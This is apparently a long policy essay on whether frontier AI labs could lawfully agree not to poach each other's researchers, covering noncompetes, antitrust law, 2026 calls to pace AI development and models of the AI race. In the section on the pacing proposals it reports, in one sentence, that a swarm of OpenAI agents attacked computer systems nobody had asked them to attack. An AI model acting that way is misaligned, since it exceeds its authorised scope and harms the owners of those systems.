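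But higher spending does not seem to produce more inventions. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei estimated that a typical increase in the enforceability of noncompetes reduced patenting by 16 to 19 percent over ten years. Reinmuth and Rockall found that the most original work suffered most under stricter enforcement, but Raffaele Conti (2014) found that companies took on riskier projects when they could enforce noncompetes, and had more breakthroughs and more failures. Patents are a poor measure of AI research because frontier labs keep many of their best methods secret.

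The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's ban on noncompetes helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Route 128 in Massachusetts, because engineers carried ideas from one employer to the next. Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer (2006) found partial support for this. Workers in California's computer industry changed employers more often than computer workers elsewhere, but Californians in other industries did not move more often than their counterparts in other states. The ban may therefore matter most where many similar companies want the same people, as in AI.

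### What a year's delay does to know-how

Methods often spread between labs within months, so a recruit's secrets lose value during a delay. The table shows how much of that value would remain if it halved every three or six months. Both rates are guesses.

| Delay | Value left if it halves every six months | Value left if it halves every three months | Working time left in the first two years |
|---|---|---|---|
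| None | 100 percent | 100 percent | 24 months |
| 3 months | 71 percent | 50 percent | 21 months |
| 6 months | 50 percent | 25 percent | 18 months |
| 12 months | 25 percent | 6 percent | 12 months |

Half or more of what Google most needs to protect goes out of date within six months. A second six months therefore protects less, but the new employer and the field lose just as much of the researcher's time. Someone who does no research for a year has to be twice as productive the next year to make up for it. If ten researchers a year left London labs and each sat out a year, a field of 1,000 would lose 1 percent of its output. That loss is small, but probably larger than the effect of the few moves the clauses prevent altogether.

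After a year away from frontier models, a recruit may also have to learn methods developed in the meantime. This makes other labs less willing to hire people who must wait, as the former DeepMind employee complained.

A researcher can also lose money during a noncompete, even on full pay. Someone who resigned from DeepMind in June 2026 with a 12-month noncompete could not have started at Anthropic until June 2027, seven months after Anthropic listed its shares. Unless Anthropic granted the shares in advance, the recruit would have missed the gains that made its existing employees rich.

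### The moves to Anthropic in 2026

John Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel all announced moves from DeepMind to Anthropic in the summer of 2026. Jumper had shared his Nobel Prize as a researcher at DeepMind in London. Any noncompetes they had did not keep them at Google, but it is unclear from the announcements when they could begin work. Constantin reported that Jumper said he would first take time to recharge, which may mean he was waiting out a noncompete or simply taking a holiday.

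Google may also have waived or shortened their noncompetes, or never imposed any. The former employees' accounts in 2025 were mostly about people working on Gemini, while these three were best known for AlphaFold.

Broader figures are no more conclusive. Zeki Data's count of people who left DeepMind for Anthropic combines staff in Britain with staff in California, and it leaves out anyone who stayed because of a noncompete.

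Comparing people on the same DeepMind teams in London and California would provide better evidence. If the noncompetes restrict people in practice, London staff should leave for competitors less often, and those who do leave should wait longer between their last day at Google and their first day in the new job. London also has fewer AI companies, which could explain some of the difference. A new British law limiting noncompetes would help separate the two explanations. If departures rose in London after the law took effect but not in California, the noncompetes had probably been keeping some people from leaving.

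### Leaving for safety reasons

Noncompetes restrict which employers someone can join, whatever their reason for leaving. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving OpenAI in May 2024. In London, under a 12-month noncompete, he might have had to wait until May 2025. A researcher who wanted to leave a careful lab for a reckless one would face the same delay. Noncompetes also weaken Amodei's race to the top, since a company has less reason to improve its safety practices if its staff cannot easily leave over them.

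A noncompete usually restricts researchers who want to leave the industry less than garden leave does. It would normally allow them to join a university, a safety nonprofit or the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, because none of these competes with Google. It may even encourage such moves, since Marx found in a survey of engineers that some people with noncompetes left their technical field to avoid a lawsuit. Garden leave applies whatever the next job is, so a researcher joining the institute would have to wait as long as one joining OpenAI.

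DeepMind's UK staff have also objected to a clause that bans them for life from criticising Google, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left in October 2026 over Google's military AI work and decided to speak publicly despite the clause. Other employees found similar terms in their own contracts and worried that these could stop them from warning about dangerous technology.

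A Google executive told staff that the company does not apply the ban to former employees, and Google has removed it from new contracts. Staff want it removed from existing contracts too. British law protects some whistleblowers, but not everyone who criticises an employer. Outlawing noncompetes alone would not extend that protection, so a researcher could become free to join a more careful company but still risk a lawsuit for explaining why.

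## The 2026 calls to slow AI: would safety make a hiring truce lawful?

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI researchers and executives publicly called for ways to slow AI development, and subscribers sued four companies for allegedly agreeing to slow it. As far as published accounts show, none of the proposals included a limit on hiring. If frontier labs agreed not to poach from each other for the sake of safety, a US court would probably treat the deal like any other no-poach agreement, because the Supreme Court has long refused to accept public safety as a reason for competitors to stop competing. Labs could lawfully limit poaching in some ways, but those that need no help from the government would cover very few researchers.

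### The calls for pacing and the White House Accord

In July employees of frontier companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its website listed 1,171 signatures, though Nolan put the number above 1,300. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration that would follow. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development.

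The statement contains nothing about hiring, although two of its signatories had been on opposite sides of Meta's hiring campaign a year earlier. Mark Chen had compared the campaign to a break-in at OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao was one of the people Meta hired from OpenAI.

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a plan. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps:

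1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second step were "legally challenging". He asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). None of the steps is about hiring. Amodei does discuss recruitment in the essay's second part, but he wants labs to compete for recruits on safety, which is nearly the opposite of a hiring truce.

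Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework but did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed a day later that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". On 29 September he and six AI companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, independent audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). He also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and supported a rapid expansion of data centres (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact,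 back data centre expansion*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The Accord therefore does not commit its signatories to slow down, and none of its reported terms concerns hiring.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in northern California (*Buist v. Anthropic PBC*). The plaintiffs are from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies broke Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and that this makes a subscription worth less. They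 want triple damages and an order for the companies to stop.

The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the favourable replies from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis as acceptance. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also argue that Amodei asked for a waiver because he knew that coordination was legally risky, and that Altman's willingness to proceed without one shows intent.

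They object to rivals agreeing among themselves, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required antitrust plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an agreement, not only similar behaviour. An executive who says that slower progress would be good has not promised to delay anything. Lehane's remark is better evidence, but the companies may have spent those weeks discussing safety tests rather than release dates. Google released three Gemini 4 models in the two months after the lawsuit, which does not look like a slowdown. However, an agreement can be illegal even if nobody carries it out.

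The case appears to be pending, since no ruling or dismissal was known by early December 2026. According to published accounts, the complaint concerns products, not jobs.

Researchers suing over a hiring truce would have an easier task than subscribers, who have to show what better models they would have had by now. Researchers could point to job offers that stopped coming. The labs would also need clear terms to make a truce work, and those terms would prove the agreement existed.

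### The engineers' safety defence

The leading case on safety as a defence is the Justice Department's 1972 suit against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had about 69,000 members in the 1970s. The society's code of ethics barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. A client who disliked the fee could start again with someone else, but could not compare prices from several engineers before choosing one.

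In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and endanger the public with badly designed structures. The Supreme Court refused to weigh that danger against the loss of competition. It held that Congress had already chosen competition, so competitors could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the Court's description of the defence as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the act.

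A court hearing a case over a hiring truce would probably proceed like this:

1. The judge would ask whether the labs had agreed with each other. A written truce would settle the matter.
2. The judge would then ask whether the truce was a necessary part of some larger joint project. If it was not, the per se rule would probably apply, as the Justice Department argued in the Silicon Valley cases, and the labs could not raise safety at all.
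3. If the judge applied the rule of reason instead, the researchers would have to show that the truce reduced competition for their work. The labs would then have to show a benefit to competition. A lower risk of catastrophe is a benefit to the public but not to competition, so *Professional Engineers* would exclude it.
4. If the labs did find a benefit that counted, the researchers could still win by showing that a less restrictive measure would have achieved it.

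The Supreme Court confirmed this approach in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021). American colleges, as employers of a sort, had agreed to limit the education-related benefits they gave to student athletes, and they asked for lenient treatment because of their social mission. The justices unanimously refused and said that such requests should go to Congress.

### The best argument for treating AI differently

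Felstead, an AI policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different in kind because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who neither buy nor sell it. Someone who hires an engineer has reason to pay for careful work, because they would lose the building if it collapsed. A person harmed by someone else's use of an AI system has no such influence, so competition may never reward enough caution. Labs could add that a hiring truce is milder than the engineers' rule, because they would still compete on price and quality and only a small group of very well-paid people would lose money.

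The argument probably fails, because the engineers' case also involved outsiders. The justices refused to consider the safety of people who drive across a bridge, even though those people did not hire its designer. An AI catastrophe could be far worse than a collapsed bridge, but that does not change who has the authority to make an exception. Antitrust law also protects people who sell their labour, however well paid. And a hiring truce is a very indirect way to prevent an accident, since a lab that stopped recruiting from OpenAI could go on building a dangerous model. An agreement to delay the model would at least address the danger directly.

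The labs might do better to argue that a truce helps competition. A 1993 appeals court ruling, *United States v. Brown University*, gives them some support. Ivy League universities and MIT had agreed to give financial aid only to students who needed it, and to offer each student similar amounts. The court told the trial judge to consider whether the agreement had opened the universities to more poor students and so widened students' choices. The labs could similarly claim that a truce gives customers safer products to choose from. But the universities were charities, and they could point to particular students who gained.

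A benefit to customers might not make a hiring truce lawful. In *Deslandes v. McDonald's* (2023), a case about restaurants that had promised not to hire each other's workers, an appeals court in Chicago wrote that gains for consumers cannot justify harm to workers. The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

### Five lawful routes

| Route | Who must approve it | Could researchers still sue? | Whom it could cover |
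|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring limit within a joint safety project | Nobody in advance | Yes, but the labs would have a good defence | Staff on the project |
| Justice Department business review letter | The department | Yes | Anyone the proposal names |
| Act of Congress | Congress and the president | Not if the act rules it out | All researchers |
| Government-imposed rules | An agency with the legal power to impose them | Probably not over conduct the rules require | All researchers |
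| Separate policies | Nobody | Only if they could show a hidden agreement | People whom one lab would have recruited |

#### A joint safety project

Labs already cooperate on some safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, tested each other's models in 2025. Felstead's longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists other ways they could cooperate, including sharing reports of accidents, pooling computing power for safety tests, and jointly building models for use in evaluations.

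The labs could promise not to recruit each other's staff from such a project while it lasted. A court might well uphold the promise if it covered only the project's staff and had an end date, as the Silicon Valley settlements required. But if two labs with 2,000 researchers between them each assigned 15 to the project, the promise would cover only 1.5 percent of them. Extending it to the other 1,970 would make it useful for slowing the race but would remove the legal justification.

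The labs could also notify the government of the project under a 1984 law on joint research. If they later lost a lawsuit over conduct the notice covered, they would owe actual damages instead of triple damages. A hiring limit broader than the project needs would be unlikely to qualify for this protection.

#### A business review letter

Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department before carrying it out and ask whether the department would sue. The department answers in a public letter. In April 2020, for instance, it told several medical distributors that it did not intend to challenge their cooperation on supplying protective equipment during the pandemic.

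Such a letter states only what the department intends at the time. It does not bind the FTC, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and the department can change its mind. To get one for a general hiring truce, the labs would have to persuade the department to approve conduct that its own guidelines describe as a possible crime. A letter about a small joint project is much more realistic.

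#### An act of Congress

Congress could exempt a hiring truce from antitrust law, as it did for the hospital residency Match, but courts read exemptions narrowly. Amodei requested a waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations", which would let two labs discuss how to test a model but not agree to stop recruiting from each other. A useful exemption would have to mention hiring, specify who was covered and for how long, and override state laws such as California's.

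It would also have to come from Congress rather than an agency. An agency's promise not to sue would not stop a case like *Buist*, which private subscribers brought.

#### Government-imposed rules

Felstead thinks the cleanest way to arrange a pause is a legal duty to stop development at specified thresholds, because a company that obeys a binding rule is not conspiring with its competitors. The same reasoning would apply to a hiring limit that the government imposed on every lab. No such rule exists, and an agency would probably need new powers from Congress to make one.

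Encouragement from officials would not make a hiring truce lawful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies had no immunity for a scheme to support petrol prices, despite their argument that the government had known of it and approved. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* reports that the White House Accord creates no binding rules, so it would not protect a hiring truce even if the companies added one to it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the Accord's terms legal force, but those terms concern audits and controls.

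The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors when it finds a threat to national defence. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, but the attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive agreement could reasonably achieve the same purpose. Officials used this power for medical supplies in 2020. To use it for a hiring truce, the president would have to see the race between American labs as a threat to national defence, but the Trump administration wants those labs to move faster than China's.

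#### Separate policies

Each lab can decide for itself whom to recruit. Anthropic could announce that it will no longer contact safety researchers at other labs, just as it decided alone not to match Meta's offers in 2025. It could not safely announce that it will stop if OpenAI does too, because that would invite OpenAI to agree. *Buist* shows how readily plaintiffs can treat one executive's public proposal and another's reply as a contract.

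Using a go-between would not remove the risk. Felstead discusses a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a safety test, and other developers pause work on similar models. In one version, each lab signs a contract only with an auditor. Felstead finds this easier to defend than a direct agreement, but notes that one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. If several labs each promised an auditor not to poach the others' researchers, and each signed because it expected the others to, a court could treat the contracts as a single agreement.

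### Should the labs get an exemption?

Supporters of an exemption argue that fear of antitrust law deters even legal cooperation. A lab's lawyers may advise against a joint project to avoid years of litigation and the risk of triple damages. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits, a smaller request than the waiver Amodei wanted two years later. Felstead supports clearer guidance and legislation for safety work but opposes a "general dispensation from antitrust law". In an earlier article for Lawfare, he suggested that the Justice Department and the FTC promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The two agencies have since asked for public comment on new guidelines for cooperation between competitors, to replace those they withdrew in 2024.

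Critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law, because they could use the exemption to stifle competition.

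Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, took a position between these two. They opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, US Chamber of Commerce, November 2026).

The experts' position seems the most convincing for safety talks. Altman's statement that OpenAI could begin without an exemption undermines the claim that labs need one, while *Buist* shows that their lawyers have reason to worry. Guidance would reassure them about joint testing and accident reports. It would do little for a hiring truce, because the uncertainty it could remove is mostly about research cooperation, and the agencies' view of no-poach agreements is already clear.

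### A hiring limit for evaluators

A much smaller restriction might be both lawful and useful. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that the evaluators Amodei wants to place inside labs would work beside people earning far more. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that an evaluator earning a fifth of that will eventually apply to Anthropic, and may be reluctant to criticise a future employer. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts.

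Congress responded to that scandal with a cooling-off rule. An accounting firm may not audit a company if one of the company's top financial executives worked on the company's audit as an employee of the firm within the previous year. The rule discourages companies from hiring their own auditors but leaves those auditors free to work anywhere else.

A lab and an evaluator such as METR could write a similar term into their contract. Anthropic might promise not to hire anyone from METR's team until a year after that person finished examining Anthropic's models. The FTC's action against Adamas shows that such terms carry some legal risk, but Adamas's restriction covered its building workers in general. A clause for evaluators would name a few people, have an end date and protect the independence of the evaluation. The risk would be lower still if the evaluators knew about the clause before taking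 the job and METR paid them more in return.

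## Would a hiring truce slow the race or make it safer?

A hiring truce would probably delay advanced AI by a few weeks at most. It could also make the race more dangerous by making it harder for researchers to leave a careless employer. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI agreed not to hire each other's technical staff for two years. Current law almost certainly prohibits this, but if it were allowed, the truce would prevent about 40 moves, at the rate of public moves on Keenable's list. None of the best-known models of the AI race includes such a truce, but they show what makes labs hurry, and therefore what a truce would have to change.

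### How rivalry erodes caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how much care to give up for speed. The winner's AI either works or causes a disaster that ruins everyone, and it is more likely to work if the winner was careful. A team that cuts its precautions slightly is therefore more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does.

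In symbols, *n* is the number of teams and *s* is a team's level of safety, from 0 to 1, which is also the chance that its AI works. Enmity, *e*, runs from 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins to 1 for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The last symbol, *μ*, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. For each small unit of safety that a team gives up, it gains *se*/*μ* from a better chance of winning and loses 1/*n* from a greater chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

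s = μ/(en)

With five teams, *μ* = 2 and full enmity, safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If enmity fell to 0.8, the chance would fall to 50 percent. Enmity in this model means how much a team loses when another team wins, and OpenAI would lose just as many customers to a better Claude with a truce as without one. A truce might still reduce enmity a little, since poaching causes ill feeling.

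The formula applies when no team knows how skilled any team is, itself included. If every team knows everyone's skill, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, *e*. At full enmity, a lead of 0.5 means a 50 percent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.3 means 70 percent. Under these assumptions, hiring that helps the second lab catch up makes the race more dangerous.

By contrast, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that a pause by the leading firm is harder to sustain when firms can hide new abilities, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of the safety research. If the risk is high enough, the leader may pause until safety research or its rival catches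 up, while the follower keeps racing.

The models probably give different results because teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close can only push them to take more risk. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can watch each other and respond. Hiring a rival's researchers is one way for a lab to learn what the rival has built in secret. A truce would limit this, which would help in Armstrong's model and hurt in Fudenberg and Koh's.

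### More firms, more speed

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model *n* equal firms that share scarce resources *R*. Each firm divides its share, *R*/*n*, between speed (*x*) and safety (*y*). In their model, when more firms share the same *R*, the industry puts more into speed in total (*nx*) and less into safety (*ny*). For example, using invented numbers, two firms with 50 units each might put 20 each into speed, for a total of 40, while five firms with 20 units each might put 12 each into speed, for a total of 60.

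Once the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

A truce would leave the number of existing labs at five, but it would not stop researchers from founding new ones. If a Google researcher who would have joined OpenAI starts a company instead, the race gains a competitor. It is uncertain whether that makes the race more dangerous. In an earlier single-author model (Polborn 2025), the most reckless competitor sets the pace for everyone, and additional competitors make the race less reckless.

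### Eighteen months or 69

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the race quantitatively in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable.

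| | Three racing labs | One rule for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power for capabilities research | 50 percent | 0.06 percent |
| Length of the takeoff period | 18 months | 69 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75 percent | 6 percent |

The rule in the right-hand column maximises the labs' joint profits, so even selfish labs would choose it if they could act as one. They race because each lab bears only part of the danger it adds and hopes to win the prize. Gan measures danger as hazard, the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe. A racing lab accepts another month's delay only if the delay lowers hazard by at least

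Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.0025), and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5). *κ* is the contest sensitivity, or how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning (0.075). For three labs, the threshold is about 0.083. Labs acting together would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.0025, since one of them gets the prize however fast they go.

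A truce among existing labs changes neither *N*, *r* nor *π*, so it leaves their reasons to race in place. It might even raise *κ*, because a head start lasts longer and is worth more if rivals cannot hire people who know the leader's methods. Doubling *κ* in the model shortens the takeoff period to 14.6 months, while halving it lengthens the period to 29.4 months. In the model, labs would also slow to the jointly chosen pace if they all published their findings at once, because none could get ahead. Hiring spreads only some findings, and with a delay, but a truce would move the labs further from full, immediate sharing.

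This seems to contradict the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leading lab becomes more careful as its lead grows. Both effects could be real, because a lab may take more care once its lead is secure, but the prospect of a secure lead gives every lab more reason to race for it.

Gan's model includes computing power but not researchers, so it cannot directly represent a hiring truce. Its inputs are also illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Gan then chose *κ* so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research.

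### What lost hiring would do to the arrival date

One way to get a rough figure is to treat the hiring that a truce prevents as a cut in research input. If *q* is the share of research input that remains, Gan's formula for the length of the takeoff period in months simplifies to

T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83/√q)

The 12 is there because growth in computing power doubles the labs' research capacity every 12 months. The square root reflects an assumption that four times the input only doubles the speed of research. The 1.83 makes the answer 18 months when nothing has been cut. For a 10 percent cut:

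1. The square root of 0.9 is 0.949, and 1.83 divided by 0.949 is 1.93.
2. Adding 1 gives 2.93, and the base-2 logarithm of 2.93 is 1.55.
3. Multiplying by 12 gives 18.6 months.

| Cut in research input | Takeoff period | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None |
| 1 percent | 18.06 months | Less than two days |
| 10 percent | 18.6 months | About 18 days |
| 50 percent | 22.1 months | About four months |

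In the model, even halving the input delays arrival by less than a quarter, because installed computing power doubles every six months and a slower lab therefore does the later work with more chips.

A truce would probably cut the field's output by well under 10 percent. The 50 moves in the earlier example raised output by 0.6 percent in the first year, or by about 4 percent if the movers were exceptional. Stopping 40 such moves would reduce output by less than those amounts. At the racing pace, even an 18-day delay would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75 percent to about 74 percent.

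The calculation treats a missing researcher like a missing chip and assumes that every lab loses the same share. It also holds the labs' decisions fixed, although a lab could offset a 10 percent loss by raising research from 50 to 56 percent of its computing power. It leaves out changes in morale, secrecy and rivalry, which could matter more than the lost research.

### What a truce might improve

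A truce would slow the spread of know-how by stopping recruits from taking methods to a rival and ending the job interviews in which candidates describe their team's work. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms are more likely to release AI too early, in a race to the bottom, when their technologies are more alike. Hiring probably makes labs' technologies more alike. But hiring is only one of the ways know-how spreads, and a truce would not stop the others.

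A truce would also make teams more stable. If a researcher loses three months of work with each move, 40 moves add up to ten lost researcher-years, and managers lose more time trying to persuade people to stay. A safety team that kept its members could finish long projects. But stability would also help the teams building more capable models, so part of this benefit would speed up the race.

A truce would stop the bidding from escalating, at least between the five labs, which would no longer need special bonuses to match each other's offers. Meta's 2025 hiring campaign may have led rivals to buy chips sooner. If so, a truce could prevent a repeat. But labs also respond to each other's models and customers, and a truce would not change that.

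Perhaps the best argument for a truce is that it could be practice for a larger agreement. Labs that kept a simple promise for two years might trust each other more when negotiating limits on training. But they could also build that trust by testing each other's models, without asking their staff to give up job offers.

### What it might make worse

#### The money saved

Lower pay would leave the labs with more money for chips. If a truce covered 2,000 researchers earning $1 million each and lowered their pay by 5.6 percent, as the Silicon Valley agreements did on average, the labs would save $112 million a year. That would have paid for about one day of Anthropic's computing power in the third quarter of 2026. The saving would be larger if the truce ended offers of $100 million or more, but much of that pay is in shares, which a lab would have to sell to investors to raise money for chips.

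In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but the effect on danger depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra resources can make them safer, because they spend some on safety. When there are so many that firms race despite expecting a loss, extra resources make them more dangerous. It is unclear whether five labs would be enough to reach that point.

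#### The power to leave

Under a truce, Jan Leike could not have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024. The threat of such departures gives managers a reason to listen to safety staff. Amodei's "race to the top" also depends mainly on this threat.

If Polborn is right that the most reckless competitor sets the pace, researchers' loss of the ability to change labs would matter most at that competitor. Its researchers have the strongest reason to move to a more careful lab, and a truce would stop them.

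Staff do not always use the threat of leaving to promote safety. OpenAI's employees used it in 2023 to bring back Sam Altman, which did not help the Superalignment team. But a hiring truce would weaken every such threat, including those made for good reasons.

#### Companies outside the truce

Start-ups could still recruit from all five labs and would face fewer competing offers. They could also become a way around the truce. A researcher might leave OpenAI for a new company, and Google could then license that company's technology and hire the researcher, much as it did with Character.AI.

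A truce would not bind Chinese labs either, but a delay of a few days or weeks would hardly change their lag, which Epoch AI put at seven months on average. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They want the United States to pursue safety measures both alone and with other countries.

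#### Cheating

Open cheating would be easy to spot, since well-known researchers usually announce their moves. In this respect, a truce would be easier to monitor than a secret training run. Disguised cheating would be harder to detect. A lab could hire a researcher as a consultant, give an engineer a management title, or claim that the person had resigned before anyone made contact. It could also promise someone a job that begins the day after the truce expires. After two years without offers, the labs might bid more aggressively than before.

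### Which way a truce pushes the lab that is behind

In the one experiment that bears directly on this question, players who were behind seemed more willing to take risks. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play competing technology companies and analysed the decisions of 338 of them. In each round, both players in a pair chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a 100-point prize.

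Unsafe choices raised the chance of a setback that wiped out a winner's earnings, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. With a 60 percent maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent chance of losing their earnings.

The two researchers had registered their main predictions in advance, and neither held up. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 percent, and a player's general taste for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns:

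- After an opponent chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were almost twice as high.
- When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.
- Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, being ahead did not seem to make them more careful.

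The evidence about falling behind is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests. The rules may also have exaggerated the effect, because a setback could hit only players who won or tied. A player who was far behind had little to lose by choosing Unsafe, whereas an AI company that causes an accident can suffer whether or not it leads. The players also risked only their own earnings, not other people's lives.

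If trailing labs do take more risks, the effect of a truce depends on whether those labs are gaining or losing researchers. Meta was behind in 2025 and recruited from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to catch up. A truce would have left it with other ways to close the gap, such as buying more chips, copying released models or cutting its tests short. But Google was behind in the summer of 2026 and losing researchers to OpenAI and Anthropic. A truce would have helped Google keep them, which might have reduced the pressure to take risks.

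One possible objection to a truce is that it freezes the leaders' advantages. This was a good objection in 2025, when Meta was hiring from stronger labs. It was weaker in 2026, when Anthropic was near the top of the rankings and attracting more researchers than it lost. A truce then would mostly have kept a leader from getting further ahead, though it would still have made it harder for labs that were behind to hire people with experience they lacked.

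The experiment's stronger result, that people respond to a rival's unsafe choice with one of their own, suggests remedies other than a hiring truce. A lab that sees a competitor skip its safety tests has the same reason to skip its own whether or not the two have a truce. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead recommends shared computing power for safety tests, partly because it supports smaller labs. This would make testing cheaper for a lab that is behind.

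### Narrower measures

#### Protected moves into safety work

Labs could make some job moves easier instead of blocking them. Each lab could promise that anyone leaving for a safety job, whether at a rival, an evaluator or a nonprofit, would face no noncompete and keep their unvested shares. Without such a promise, a researcher with $5 million in unvested shares may not be able to afford to take a job at an evaluator such as METR.

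It is hard to decide which jobs count as safety work, because much safety research also improves products. The AI Futures Project faces the same problem in its proposals for computing power and suggests publication as a test, since a company has little reason to disguise capabilities research as safety research if its competitors can read the results. Labs could similarly protect a researcher's move only if the new employer promises to publish the results of the work, except for dangerous details.

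#### Secondments to evaluators

Labs could also lend researchers to evaluators for a year while continuing to pay them. METR's assessment of Anthropic in 2026 took only about half a researcher-year. If five labs each lent ten people, evaluators would gain 50 researcher-years annually. Evaluators would need these staff if Congress adopted the principles in Amodei's November essay, which include placing evaluators inside labs (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

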